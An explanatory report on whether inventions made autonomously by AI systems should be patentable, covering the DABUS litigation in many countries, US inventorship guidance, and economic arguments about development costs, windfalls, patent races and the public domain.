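# Patents on machine-made inventions and the pace of automated research

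## How patents work and how the law treats machine-made inventions

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A government grants it in return for a published account of how the invention works, and it usually lasts 20 years from the date of filing. Nearly every patent system assumes that the inventor is a person, and for most of their history there was little reason to consider other cases. AI systems now propose drug molecules and run laboratory experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) surveys machines that form hypotheses, test them with robots and revise them based on the results. In most countries, an invention that such a system makes on its own cannot be patented. Whether it should be is partly a legal question and mostly an economic one. The answer affects how much firms invest in automated research, how much of that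 research the public gets to see, and who controls the machines that do it.

### The exchange

Inventions need support because finding an idea can cost a great deal and copying it often costs very little. Suppose a firm spends $100 million to find and test a drug that costs $5 a box to make. A rival buys one box, works out the molecule and sells its own version for $6. The first firm has to roughly match that price and never earns back its $100 million. If it expects this, it may never develop the drug. American Action Forum's *Is AI an Inventor Under Patent Law?* gives the standard American account of how patents help, which is that people develop new products because they know the law will reserve the profits for them. The strength of this effect varies between industries, and economists have long argued about it.

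With a patent, the firm in the example can recover its money by charging $60 a box until the term runs out. A patient who can afford only $20 goes without, even though a box costs $5 to make. Other researchers may need the firm's permission to build on the drug. In return, the public gets a description of the drug that anyone can read, and that anyone can use once the patent ends. The public also gets the drug itself if the firm would not have developed it without a patent. Otherwise, the description is all the public gets for the higher price.

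A patent application ends with numbered claims, which define what the owner may stop others from doing. The claimed invention must be new. It must also be non-obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, a requirement European lawyers call inventive step. Examiners judge both requirements against the prior art, which is everything already public.

The main alternative to a patent is a trade secret, which is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. The owner can sue an employee who steals it, but not someone who discovers the same thing independently or learns it by taking the product apart. A trade secret has no fixed term and needs no named inventor. Secrecy suits a manufacturing process that stays inside the factory much better than a drug, whose structure a competent chemist can usually work out from a sample. It also leaves other researchers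 without a published description of the invention.

### Three kinds of cost

The $100 million in the example lumps together three kinds of spending, and they behave quite differently once machines do the research.

In this report, an invention machine is an AI system that is expensive to build but then produces candidate inventions cheaply. Its builder pays up front for training, data and perhaps a robotic laboratory, and can spread that cost over everything the machine produces.

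The next cost is that of producing one more idea, such as a molecule or a circuit design, and this is the one that has been falling. The trade magazine R&D World describes how MIT researchers used a neural network in 2020 to screen more than 100 million compounds and found halicin, an antibiotic that works against drug-resistant bacteria. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had designed and run more than 36,000 protein-synthesis experiments in six months.

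Development cost is the cost of turning an idea into a product on sale, including testing, clinical trials, regulatory approval and scale-up. A cheaper search does little by itself to make a trial cheaper. Insilico Medicine's fibrosis treatment, which many people call an AI-discovered drug, reached a milestone in 2025 in phase 2a, the kind of mid-stage patient trial that any drug candidate must go through.

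Much of the disagreement over machine-made inventions is about which costs a patent has to repay. A patent covers the idea, so if ideas have become nearly free, it can seem to reward very little, unless exclusive sales also pay for the machine or the trials.

### DABUS around the world

Stephen Thaler, an American physicist and computer scientist, brought the leading test cases on whether a machine can be an inventor. He says that his AI system DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience) conceived two products by itself: a food container with a fractal surface that helps with insulation and stacking, and a flashing light that attracts attention in search-and-rescue emergencies. In July 2019 he filed two US applications with DABUS as the sole inventor. He argued that he had contributed nothing to the conception, so naming himself would be a false statement to the government.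 Attorney Ryan Abbott's Artificial Inventor Project litigated the cases without charge. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship* (2026), a compilation by the United Nations intellectual property agency, WIPO, follows the applications through sixteen countries and the European Patent Office.

The United States patent office refused the applications without examining the inventions. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). It reasoned that the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and that the inventor's oath refers to "himself or herself", never "itself". Thaler argued that patents on machine-made inventions would serve the purposes of patent law by encouraging innovation and public disclosure. The judges found this speculative and held that it could not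 override the text. The law firm Foley & Lardner noted that the court did not discuss conception, the mental act on which earlier decisions had relied. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023. Because the wording of the statute decided the case, American courts have examined the economic argument for such patents very little.

The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023, and added that owning an AI system does not give anyone a right to patents on what it produces. The judges said the ruling did not concern the broader question of whether advances made by an autonomous machine are patentable (Insurance Journal, 2023). The Board of Appeal of the European Patent Office has also held that only humans can be inventors, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. In Canada, Thaler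 argued that whoever owns a thing also owns what it produces. The commissioner of patents refused his application in June 2025, and he has appealed.

Thaler won once in court, in 2021, when a judge of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that an AI system could be an inventor. The full court reversed the decision in April 2022, on the ground that Australian law rewards inventions that arise from the mind of a natural person, and the High Court refused a further appeal. In July 2021, South Africa issued a patent with DABUS as the inventor, but this shows little beyond South African procedure, because the office there does no substantive examination and South African law does not define "inventor". Managing IP's *DABUS* added that opponents could still challenge the registration.

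Japan has gone furthest in the other direction. Its Intellectual Property High Court held in January 2025 that the right to obtain a patent arises only when a natural person is the inventor. So if no human invented something, nobody can patent it, whoever the application names as inventor. The Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026, and SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law, expects the legislature to take up the question.

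Hardly any of these offices considered whether the container or the light deserved a patent on its merits, but India's did. In April 2026 its controller of patents refused the application because DABUS lacks legal personality and because Thaler had not overcome the objection that the claimed invention lacked an inventive step.

Courts disagree more about whether a human may be named as inventor in the machine's place. In Switzerland, Thaler made a fallback request to name himself, and the Federal Administrative Court granted it in June 2025. Under the test in the court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person qualifies by contributing substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognising the result as a patentable invention and applying for the patent. Thaler had trained and used DABUS and had recognised the value of its output, so the court sent the application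 back for examination with him as inventor. German courts take a similar approach. The Federal Patent Court let Thaler name himself with a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention, and the Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that a human contribution is enough if it substantially influenced the overall success.

After losing in the Supreme Court in Britain, Thaler tried the same approach there and named himself as the inventor on a related application. The patent office refused it because its files showed that he had never believed he was the inventor, and the High Court dismissed his appeal in 2025. The office does not normally investigate such statements, so someone who had named himself as the inventor of the same invention from the start would probably not have been challenged.

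These cases all rely on Thaler's own account of what DABUS did, and there is some reason to doubt it. The Swiss court found that he had contributed enough to count as the inventor. In June 2023 a court in Seoul, which also ruled against him, found no substantiated evidence that any AI system could act independently of algorithms or data that humans supply. That point has become weaker since, but DABUS remains a poor test of what a fully automated laboratory could do.

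### Conception, and the American guidance

When an American applicant names a human inventor, the test is whether that person conceived the invention, meaning that they formed in their mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The person must have a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan, and it must be clear enough that someone of ordinary skill could make it work without extensive further research.

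The leading case, *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), concerned the drug AZT. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had the idea of using it against HIV, and government scientists then ran tests that showed it was active. For most of the disputed patents, the court held that the company's scientists had conceived the invention before the tests, so the government scientists were not inventors. But courts accept that conception sometimes happens only when the invention is made to work. That exception may matter a good deal to people who test a machine's proposals.

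The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has twice issued guidance on how inventorship rules apply to AI. Its February 2024 guidance borrowed the test for deciding which members of a human team count as joint inventors, known as the *Pannu* factors after a 1998 case. Each person must make a significant contribution to the invention that is not trivial compared with the whole and goes beyond explaining what the field already knows. Under the 2024 guidance, the office could grant a patent if each claim had at least one human who met this standard, even if the AI system had contributed enough to be a co-inventor had it been human. Designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution to a specific problem might count as a significant contribution, but giving the system a general goal did not.

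In November 2025 the office withdrew all of this. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the joint-inventor factors only between humans. It treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, that may "provide services and generate ideas". When one person works with an AI system, the only issue is whether that person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense. The office presumes that the people named in an application are the true inventors, and it will not accept a priority claim based on a foreign application that names an AI tool as sole inventor.

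It is hard to say whether the new rule is stricter or looser than the old one. Read literally, it is stricter, because a lone scientist must have had the complete solution in mind, whereas a significant contribution used to be enough. But examiners no longer have to weigh the machine's contribution against the human's, and a scientist who adopts an idea from a tool can say that she conceived the invention with the tool's help. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the change will have much practical effect. It also finds the new guidance arguably less clear than the old when an AI system supplies some or all of the core idea, which is the case that matters most for this report.

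The guidance also does not bind judges. According to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from November on an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody, the courts have yet to rule on the tool approach. The firm expects defendants in patent suits to argue that no human invented what they are accused of copying. It reads a recent case, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, to mean that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent. It advises keeping specific prompts as evidence. Giving a system the genetic data of particular cancer patients and telling it to find genes that meet set conditions looks like using a tool. Asking it to find every possible therapy in a body of cancer data does not look like using a tool, so the owner would need to show creative selection or testing by a human afterwards. The firm suggests considering secrecy instead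 of a patent where no human inventor is apparent.

Lawyers at another firm, Sterne Kessler, warn in *AI Is Inventing Molecules* that the approach will encourage patents whose inventorship proves wrong and impossible to correct. They want Congress to let owners file without naming an inventor. Congress has shown little sign of doing so. None of the bills in the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026), updated to 12 August, deals with AI inventorship. The closest would speed up the examination of patents on AI technology, and another would widen the kinds of subject matter that can be patented, which is a separate issue. Yabe's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* (2025) describes how Japan's government has begun to study the matter. Japan's patent policy panel will discuss AI again, according to MLex's *Japan patent panel to revisit AI, cross-border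 invention rules*.

### Where the line falls

An AI-assisted invention is one that a human conceived with the help of an AI system. In an AI-generated invention, an AI system conceived the specific solution and no human did. *AI and Inventorship* (Scaria, 2025) distinguishes the two by how much humans intervened, and counts inventions with "minimal or no" intervention as AI-generated. The American test depends on who arrived at the solution, so a person can pose the problem, pay for the computing and run the routine experiments without becoming an inventor. WIPO treats a machine that starts inventing without even a start signal as a theoretical case for now, but a machine that solves a problem a human has set is a much more practical concern.

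Many real cases fall between the two. Humans told the network to look for antibiotics, and it picked out halicin, which was already known as a possible diabetes treatment. Human scientists appear on the resulting patent filings. In the Ginkgo experiments, GPT-5 proposed a reagent swap that was central to a 40 per cent cost saving, before it had access to the paper that set the earlier benchmark. Humans had improved the reagents and decided what the model could read, and when. Nobody filed for a patent, so the question of who conceived each part did not have to be settled.

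Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for molecules that might block a certain enzyme and gets two hundred. She picks one, sees that the liver would break it down too quickly, and replaces part of it. She can write out the final structure and explain how to make it. Under the American test she is very probably the inventor of that molecule, and a Swiss or German court should reach the same conclusion even more easily.

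A firm might instead give a team of AI agents only the name of the disease. The agents choose the enzyme, design the molecule, order its synthesis from a robotic laboratory, interpret the results and write a report. Nobody at the firm had the molecule in mind until the agents had finished, so in the United States and Japan the firm would have no inventor to name and could not get a valid patent. In Switzerland it might be able to name whoever trained and ran the agents, if that person also recognised the result as an invention, although the agents' report would already have done so. The firm's molecule could be identical to the chemist's and would need the same clinical trials, but without a patent, any rival could copy it once it was on sale.

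## The case for granting patents on machine-made inventions

Supporters of patents on AI-generated inventions think a firm whose AI agents invent something should get the same patent as a chemist who invents it. Some think the patent is meant to fund the AI, and others think it is meant to fund the work of turning the AI's idea into a product.

### Paying for the machine

The best-known supporter is Ryan Abbott, the law professor and physician behind the DABUS cases. His law review article *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016) makes the case for computer inventors. The Register (2016) quoted him as saying that the prospect of a patent would not motivate an AI system but would motivate computer scientists to build inventive ones.

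Abbott (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee, roughly, that patents on the output of inventive AI systems encourage people to build those systems and use them on particular problems. On this argument, people will do more of both if the output is worth more, and an unpatented output is worth less because rivals can copy it. A patent on the machine itself stops rivals from copying the machine but not from copying a molecule that the machine designed.

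The reward reaches the right people only if they own the patent. Abbott would name the AI system as the inventor and give the patent to the system's owner, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Owners, developers and users could agree on a different split by contract. He thinks naming the system would also let the public know how the invention came about and stop people from claiming credit for a machine's work.

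Abbott also argues that refusing these patents revives the "flash of genius" test, which courts sometimes applied until Congress abolished it in 1952. Congress provided that how someone made an invention could not count against it, so a chemist who finds a drug by mechanically testing thousands of compounds can patent it. Abbott sees no reason to treat a machine's search differently. The Federal Circuit read the 1952 provision more narrowly, as a rule about obviousness only. That settles the law for now, but there is still a policy question about which researchers a firm should use. Abbott (2023) told senators in written answers that firms should choose people or AI systems according to which are better at innovating. The present rule gives a firm a reason to keep a human in the process just to have an inventor to name.

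He added that investors need to know that using AI in research will not invalidate a patent years later. This may be the strongest part of his case, because it does not depend on how much encouragement the builders of machines need. A firm that now keeps its prompts as evidence of human conception would no longer have to, and a defendant accused of copying could not avoid liability by showing that a machine produced the invention. Scientists who did conceive their inventions would also benefit, since they would not have to prove it.

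Abbott's argument from international competition has held up less well. In 2023 he expected major foreign markets to allow patents on AI-generated inventions and feared that the United States would fall behind. Since then the highest courts in Britain and Japan have ruled against Thaler. Abbott was partly right about Germany, where the courts let an application name a human as the inventor in place of the machine.

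The main argument also has a gap, because raising the value of a machine's output does not necessarily lead anyone to build a machine they would not have built anyway. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, examined this step by assuming that a machine invents by itself and that each invention costs nothing. Nobody then needs a reward for the next invention, and only the cost of the machine is left to recover. Whether its builder can do that without patents on the output depends on how much the machine cost and how else its output can earn money. Without patents or another way to earn money, few people will build one. If patents cover everything a productive machine invents, the owner may collect far more than the machine cost. They call this a windfall, but also suggest treating the machine and its output as one "mega invention", with more patents going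 to the more fruitful machines. They conclude that the incentive to invent does not by itself show whether these inventions should be patentable.

Abbott concedes part of this. He told the senators that if AI could solve technical problems with ease, there would be less need to reward people for inventing or for disclosing what they had found, though he called that world "likely distant". His concession already has some force in fields where the search for candidates has become cheap. American Action Forum, which restates the incentive argument on behalf of AI owners, also admits that a 20-year monopoly becomes harder to justify as discovery becomes cheaper. But Abbott maintains that even if AI could solve technical problems with ease, somebody would still have to pay for clinical trials.

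### Paying for development

De Rassenfosse and colleagues think this point makes a better argument for patents. They separate the cost of inventing from the cost of development, which for them also includes market research and distribution.

Suppose that, of the $100 million in the earlier drug example, the firm spent $30 million finding the molecule and $70 million testing it. An AI system that finds the molecule for nothing saves the firm $30 million. The firm still has to earn back the other $70 million, and without a patent a rival can still undercut it at $6 a box. A firm that expects this will not start the trials, and each firm would rather wait for another to do the testing.

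Supporters of patents on machine-made inventions compare an unprotected invention to air, which nobody can sell where everybody already has it. A Swiss company can sell canned mountain air only because clean air is scarce in some places. They argue that a firm will invest in an invention only if something makes it scarce, and that a patent does this.

The argument has limits, some of which its proponents point out. If an invention needs no further investment, competing firms will adopt it at once and their customers will get the whole benefit. A patent on such an invention would mostly raise its price, unless the owner would otherwise have kept it secret. Patents also matter less to a company that both invents and sells, since it may earn enough from its own products, though this is presumably less true where rivals can easily copy them.

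Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more recent version of the argument in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). They start from the claim that the cost of producing one more scientific idea is approaching zero. Testing an idea in the physical world will probably remain expensive unless somebody invests heavily in laboratories. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, a trend called Eroom's law, and they cite an estimate of about $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market. Trials also need volunteers, who are in limited supply. So when AI systems propose more drugs, those drugs have to wait to be tested.

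They therefore argue that a complete absence of protection would probably weaken the incentive to pay for expensive testing and leave more ideas unexplored. They also warn that it could push rich firms towards secrecy, though they accept that a growing public domain is good for open science. They offer no new evidence on how investors behave, but they suggest that the earlier argument becomes more important as AI improves, because testing makes up a growing share of the total cost.

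The argument from testing costs is strong for drugs but weak for, say, a scheduling method that a firm can try out on a computer in an afternoon. Tomašev and colleagues expect progress to be fastest where a computer can check the result, and there the testing costs that justify a patent may be small. Testing costs can also fall over time. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

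Tomašev and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems for science and whose parent company could own many patents if machine-made inventions qualified. They say, though, that any new protection should stop firms with the most computing power from gaining outsized influence. As far as the press reported, Google was not asking in 2023 for AI systems to be recognized as inventors. Its head of patent policy told senators that humans were properly named as inventors in the industry's uses of AI at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks US for Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Patents* (2023). That position would be harder to hold for the autonomous systems that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

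### Selling an idea without giving it away

So far the same firm has owned the idea and developed it. Now suppose an AI laboratory with no experience of clinical trials finds a promising molecule and wants to sell it to a drug company. The company will not pay until it knows what the molecule is. Once it knows, it has no reason to pay, because it can make the molecule itself. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow.

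With a patent, the laboratory can show the company everything and still sue if the company uses the molecule without paying. Patents also help buyers and sellers find each other. An owner who relies on secrecy has to approach possible buyers one at a time, whereas a published patent application lets buyers come to the owner. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a study by Deepak Hegde and Hong Luo, who found that licensing deals happened sooner once the United States began publishing applications 18 months after filing instead of when it granted the patent. Because the study covered inventions that were heading for patents anyway, it does not show how many deals would have fallen through without them.

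Supporters expect small firms to suffer most without patents. Elluru (2023), of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told the Senate that patents are often "the only currency a company has" in its dealings with others. A start-up that had a machine for inventing but no factory would have little else to offer.

The legal scholar Michael Burstein has argued that people exchange information without patents in a range of ways, the most familiar being a confidentiality agreement. Tomašev and colleagues suggest automating this with a digital token for each trade secret. Buying the token would immediately bind a laboratory to a contract on confidentiality and commercial use. Such a contract might solve the seller's problem, but it does little for the buyer, because once the drug is on sale, people who signed nothing can analyse it. A drug company that expects this will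 offer a low price for the secret. The argument from trade in ideas therefore depends on the development argument more than it first appears, at least for products that are easy to copy.

It is unclear how much of this trade there would be. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite research finding that roughly 12 to 16 per cent of US patents change owners at some point. They speculate that invention machines will raise the share, because building one takes very different skills from bringing a product to market. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a similar split, with AI laboratories acting as "idea factories" and separate robotic laboratories doing the experiments. If large drug companies run AI systems in-house instead, the trade argument will matter much less.

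### The 28,000 government patents

De Rassenfosse and colleagues call their overall argument an "uneasy case" for patents, since patents also restrict competition and access, and they say it is hard to be definitive. Part of their support for it is historical. They compare American public research organisations in 1980 to an invention machine. Taxpayers had paid for the research, so nobody needed a patent as a reward for doing it. The government kept many of the resulting patents and often licensed them to anyone who asked. When rivals could get the same licence, a firm considering developing one of these inventions was in much the same position as if there had been no patent.

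Before the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, firms had licensed fewer than 5 per cent of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25 to 30 per cent of the patents that the government had let companies keep, according to GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors. The act allowed universities, other non-profit organisations and small businesses to own patents on their federally funded inventions, and allowed agencies to grant exclusive licences. University patenting and licensing income rose afterwards. If the parallel holds, a large stock of unprotected machine-made inventions would also go unused.

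However, the two groups of patents were very different to begin with. Eisenberg (1996), in *Public Research and Private Development*, went back to the government's 1976 survey. Of the 28,021 patents in the portfolio, 17,632 (63 per cent) came from the Department of Defense, which generally let its contractors keep a patent if they wanted it. The government was therefore left largely with patents on inventions that the contractors had turned down, so it is not surprising that other firms did not want them either. A Commerce Department official later told Congress that most of them were not very valuable and that nobody should have filed for them. The companies had kept only a small number of patents, presumably the ones they thought worth having.

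Recipients of federal money still choose which of the resulting inventions to own. Between 2020 and 2024, they declined to own about 21 per cent of them, and GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) lists low commercial potential as the most common reason.

Eisenberg found a better comparison in the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which was more reluctant than the Department of Defense to give patents away and so probably held more valuable ones. Firms had licensed 75 of its 325 patents, or 23 per cent. That is close to the rate for company-held patents, which suggests that much of the gap in licensing between government and company patents came from the quality of the inventions. The sample is small, and some of the licences may have been exclusive, so it does not show that firms would have developed the inventions without protection. Licence counts are also a poor measure of use.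 A 1968 study for the government treated it as common knowledge that firms used government-owned inventions without a formal licence.

The evidence from after 1980 does not support the comparison either. Between 1980 and 1991, patents awarded to the 100 universities with the most research nearly quadrupled, from 290 to 1,112, while university research spending rose by about 75 per cent in real terms. But universities can patent and license more without the public getting more products. Sampat (2003) found little evidence that the growth in university patenting and licensing had increased technology transfer, and no systematic evidence that it had harmed public science. GAO said in 1998 that no study had isolated the effect of the Bayh-Dole Act. Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *Universities*, thought that universities seemed to have lost sight of the Act's main purpose, getting inventions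 developed and used.

The 5 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about machine-made inventions. An AI system that generates thousands of candidates will produce many that nobody wants, and firms will ignore those whether or not anyone can patent them.

The reasoning about development costs still holds, because it never depended on that figure. Eisenberg thought there were powerful arguments for letting commercial contractors keep their patents. The firm that made an invention usually understands it best and is the most willing to invest in it, as long as it can expect some protection from competitors. She was less persuaded about universities, which have to find a commercial partner whoever owns the patent. Some of them told Congress that they preferred non-exclusive licences anyway, and she could not see how such licences would encourage anyone to develop a product. The same would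 be true of an AI laboratory that licensed its patents to anyone who asked. The argument fits best where one company intends to take a machine's idea through expensive testing and rivals could easily copy the result. That describes the drug industry well, but Eisenberg warned that drug and biotechnology firms depend on patents perhaps more than firms in other industries, and that she might have reached different conclusions in another field.

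## The case for leaving machine-made inventions unpatented

The argument that patents are needed to fund development is weakest for inventions that need little testing, such as a better coating for tin cans. Critics of patents on AI-generated inventions start with these cases. They think the public would get most such inventions without patents and could then use them freely.

### Paying for what would have appeared anyway

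Suppose a packaging company asks an AI system for a can coating that uses less resin. The system returns a good recipe after $500 of computing, and the company's engineers confirm in a week that it works. The company would start using the recipe at once because it cuts costs. A patent would also let the company keep rivals from using the recipe for 20 years, or charge them for it. Shoppers would then pay more for food in the rivals' cans, and the public would gain only the published recipe, because the company would have made and used the invention without a patent.

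De Rassenfosse (2026), in *Patents after the Invention Machine*, argues that when a machine can produce each additional candidate invention at very little cost, patents may give the machine's owner broad exclusive rights over inventions that would have emerged without patents. He argues that the debate over whether a machine can be an inventor has distracted people from this problem, and he would first ask whether society should reward AI-generated inventions through patents at all.

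His emphasis has shifted. When he presented an early version of *AI-Generated Inventions* at WIPO in September 2022, he gave one slide to the argument against patents, that machines need no incentive and so a patent on the machine is enough. He spent the rest of the talk answering it and concluded that AI-generated inventions should be patentable. He was more hesitant in the article he published with Jaffe and Wasserman in 2023, and by 2026 he was warning mainly about windfalls.

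The 2023 article also gives a reason to expect that many machine-made inventions would appear anyway. At any given time, existing knowledge puts many inventions within reach, an idea that goes back at least to William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who asked in 1922 whether inventions are inevitable. How many of them people make has depended partly on human ingenuity and on the money available to search for them. *AI-Generated Inventions* points out that AI loosens both limits. If five packaging companies use similar AI systems and one of them misses the coating this year, another will probably find it. The windfall argument therefore works if somebody would have made the invention soon, even if the company that got the patent would not have.

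Lital Helman makes a related argument in *Artificial Inventorship* (*2nd Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, 2024). Patents impose high costs on the public, which lawmakers accept because people would otherwise invent too little. AI needs no incentive to invent, so Helman thinks the law could lower the social cost of inventions without reducing their supply.

Put that way, the argument is weaker than it sounds, because the incentive is meant for the people who use the machine. A microscope needs no incentive either, yet the law still gives patents to people who buy microscopes and discover things with them. Whether those people need a patent depends on how much they have to spend, and de Rassenfosse's version of the argument is better because it addresses that cost. Helman would not refuse patents altogether but would reduce protection as the AI system's contribution grew, so an invention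 that no human helped to conceive would presumably get little or none.

*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) applies similar reasoning to copyright. Raw AI output would belong to everyone, and a writer who edited it would own only the edits. Full rights would be a windfall for users who had done very little creative work. Writers would still polish their drafts without full rights, because buyers want good ones. The comparison with patents is limited because polishing a draft costs much less than building a factory. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman left copyright out of their analysis because they thought the incentives were different.

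### Racing to file

When two firms make the same invention independently, the patent normally goes to the one that files first. Suppose two firms have similar machines, and one would find a battery material in March and the other in April. If the patent is worth $50 million, the first firm collects all of it, though its work gets the material to the public only a month sooner. Each firm therefore has a reason to spend millions on extra computing to beat the other. Most of that money goes toward speeding up a discovery that would have happened anyway, and the losing firm may get nothing for what it spent.

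Prospect theory, a standard defence of patents, holds that once one firm has the patent, rivals stop duplicating its work and it can develop the invention in an orderly way, much as a miner works a claim. Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer (2020), in *Intellectual Property Justification for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that intellectual property might reduce such duplication, but they think the theory is irrelevant where firms already have enough exclusivity by other means. The theory also covers only what happens after filing. By stopping rivals from that point on, a patent gives firms more reason to race to file first.

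King suggests that a wealthy organisation could generate and screen very large numbers of molecules, materials or processes and build dense patent portfolios covering whole areas of technology. Firms that expected their rivals to do this would probably race to file on as many candidates as they could before they knew which ones were any good.

Without patents, firms would have no reason to race to file, though they would still race to be first on sale. Not all racing is wasteful, since a drug that arrives a year sooner can save many lives. If only AI-generated inventions were refused patents, firms would still race to file on whatever their chemists had conceived with an AI system's help. The amount of waste depends a good deal on how similar the firms' AI systems are. Firms with different data and laboratories would tend to find different things, so they would have less to race for.

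### Free inputs for other researchers

Researchers often build on earlier inventions. If nobody owns a new battery material, a university laboratory can modify it or combine it with another group's electrolyte without asking permission. If a firm owns it, the laboratory may have to find the owner and negotiate a licence. How often patents block later research is a separate empirical question, but the delays they may cause matter more as ideas become quicker to generate. When an AI system can propose the next improvement in an hour, three months of licensing talks account for nearly all of the delay. Helman expects weaker protection for AI-generated inventions to increase research that builds on earlier work.

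A published invention also becomes prior art, so nobody else can patent it later. A large public stock of machine-made inventions would therefore leave firms with fewer inventions to race to patent.

Kop (2019), in *AI & Intellectual Property*, would give this public stock its own legal status, *Res Publicae ex Machina* ("public property from the machine"), an idea he takes from Roman law's categories of property. An invention would qualify if the AI system behind it had worked independently enough to cross an "autonomy threshold", and it could then carry an official public-domain mark. His example is a flu vaccine that an AI system called SAM develops by itself. A sound recording that a human made with a machine's help would not qualify. Kop thinks many people would gain from this arrangement and no person or company would lose.

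The vaccine is an odd example because it shows where Kop's claim fails. The vaccine would still need clinical trials, and patients would go without it if no firm paid for them without a patent. The claim fits the can coating much better, but even there the public gains little unless the company discloses the recipe. Refusing a patent does not oblige anyone to publish, and people can't put a public-domain mark on an invention they don't know about.

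### Who has to prove the case

Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer, of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, take a different approach from Kop. They go through the usual justifications for intellectual property to see which apply to AI.

Some justifications for patents hold that people should own what they have laboured on, that creations express their maker's personality, or that society owes creators a reward. These all assume a human creator, so they weaken as human guidance decreases. Hilty and colleagues considered whether the work people put into building an AI system might "live on" in what it later produces, and concluded that this stretches the theories too far.

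The other justification is economic. Exclusive rights interfere with free competition, so granting them requires showing that the market would fail without them. They found no such failure for AI tools but left the question open for the tools' output. Protection might be justified where a firm had made a real investment in producing the output and would stop investing if it could not get the money back. They added that AI may have cut those costs drastically, although some AI-driven research still takes a lot of money and labour.

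A larger group at the institute was firmer a year later. Drexl, Hilty and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Law* that a new right for AI output was "not justified according to the current state of knowledge", and that those who wanted one bore the burden of proof. The institute's project page, *Interactions between artificial intelligence and intellectual property law*, also cites the lack of an innovation-based justification and describes how the researchers turned instead to who can get the data that AI systems need.

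These findings only partly support refusing patents. The 2021 statement was about creating a new right for AI output, whereas Abbott wants to extend an existing one. On patents, the group thought the problem had not yet come up. It considered claims of autonomous invention indefensible because people still had to frame problems, choose the data and interpret the results. AI agents can now do much of this, so that part of the analysis is out of date.

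The argument about the burden of proof has held up better. There are no good natural experiments comparing societies with and without patents, as *AI-Generated Inventions* acknowledges, so whichever side has to prove its case will struggle. Drexl and colleagues would put the burden on people who want a new exclusive right, while Abbott's view that patent law should apply regardless of how an invention was made would put it on people who want to exclude some inventions from an existing right. The choice of who bears the burden may therefore decide the question.

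### Who pays for the machine

The main objection to refusing patents is Abbott's, that fewer people will build invention machines if rivals can copy the output.

One reply is to patent the machine and leave its inventions unpatented. Someone who patents a machine for making screws does not get another patent on each screw. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman call this comparison misleading because a customer has to pay for each additional screw, while anyone can reuse a published idea for free. A patent on the machine may also be hard to get and easy to avoid. European law does not allow patents on mathematical models or computer programs as such, and Drexl and colleagues note that a rival could in principle design a different model that performs about as well.

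Keeping the machine secret looks more promising. Drexl and colleagues think trade secrets, contracts and technical barriers already protect AI models well enough, including their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Unlike a drug, an invention machine never has to leave its owner's premises. Hilty and colleagues add that rivals may lack the data and expertise to build their own, and that many AI systems are hard to understand from the outside. These barriers don't stop rivals from copying the machine's inventions once they are on sale, but they do let the owner charge others to use the machine.

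Customers will pay less for access to a machine if they cannot patent what it invents, but this matters less when the machine has other uses. GPT-5, which ran the Ginkgo experiments, is a general-purpose model that OpenAI also sold for writing software and answering questions. A company with that kind of business can cover the cost of its model without income from inventions. This is probably the best of the replies, but it is much weaker for a robotic laboratory that can only work on one class of materials and has few other customers.

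Firms also profit from being first to market. Wang (2025), in *Patentability of Synthetic Creativity*, argues that AI can make research so much more efficient that a firm gains a competitive advantage without patents, and that too many patents on the results would create artificial scarcity. But rivals have AI systems too, and may use them to work out how a product was made and copy it sooner. A six-month lead may be worth a lot in phone components, but it is worth much less to a firm that has spent eight years testing a drug.

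### Where the critics give ground

Several of these authors make exceptions or stop short of a firm conclusion. De Rassenfosse wants the law to preserve incentives in industries such as pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where turning a concept into a product on sale is still expensive. He and his co-authors made this development argument in 2023 as the main reason for granting patents, but he now uses it to justify an exception. Wang concludes that both granting and refusing patents can be justified, partly because inventors who use machine learning still value patents. *Artificial Creations* (2020) cites a 2018 proposal by the American scholar Michael McLaughlin to leave AI inventions unpatentable, and objects that it would discourage promising work in areas such as drug development.

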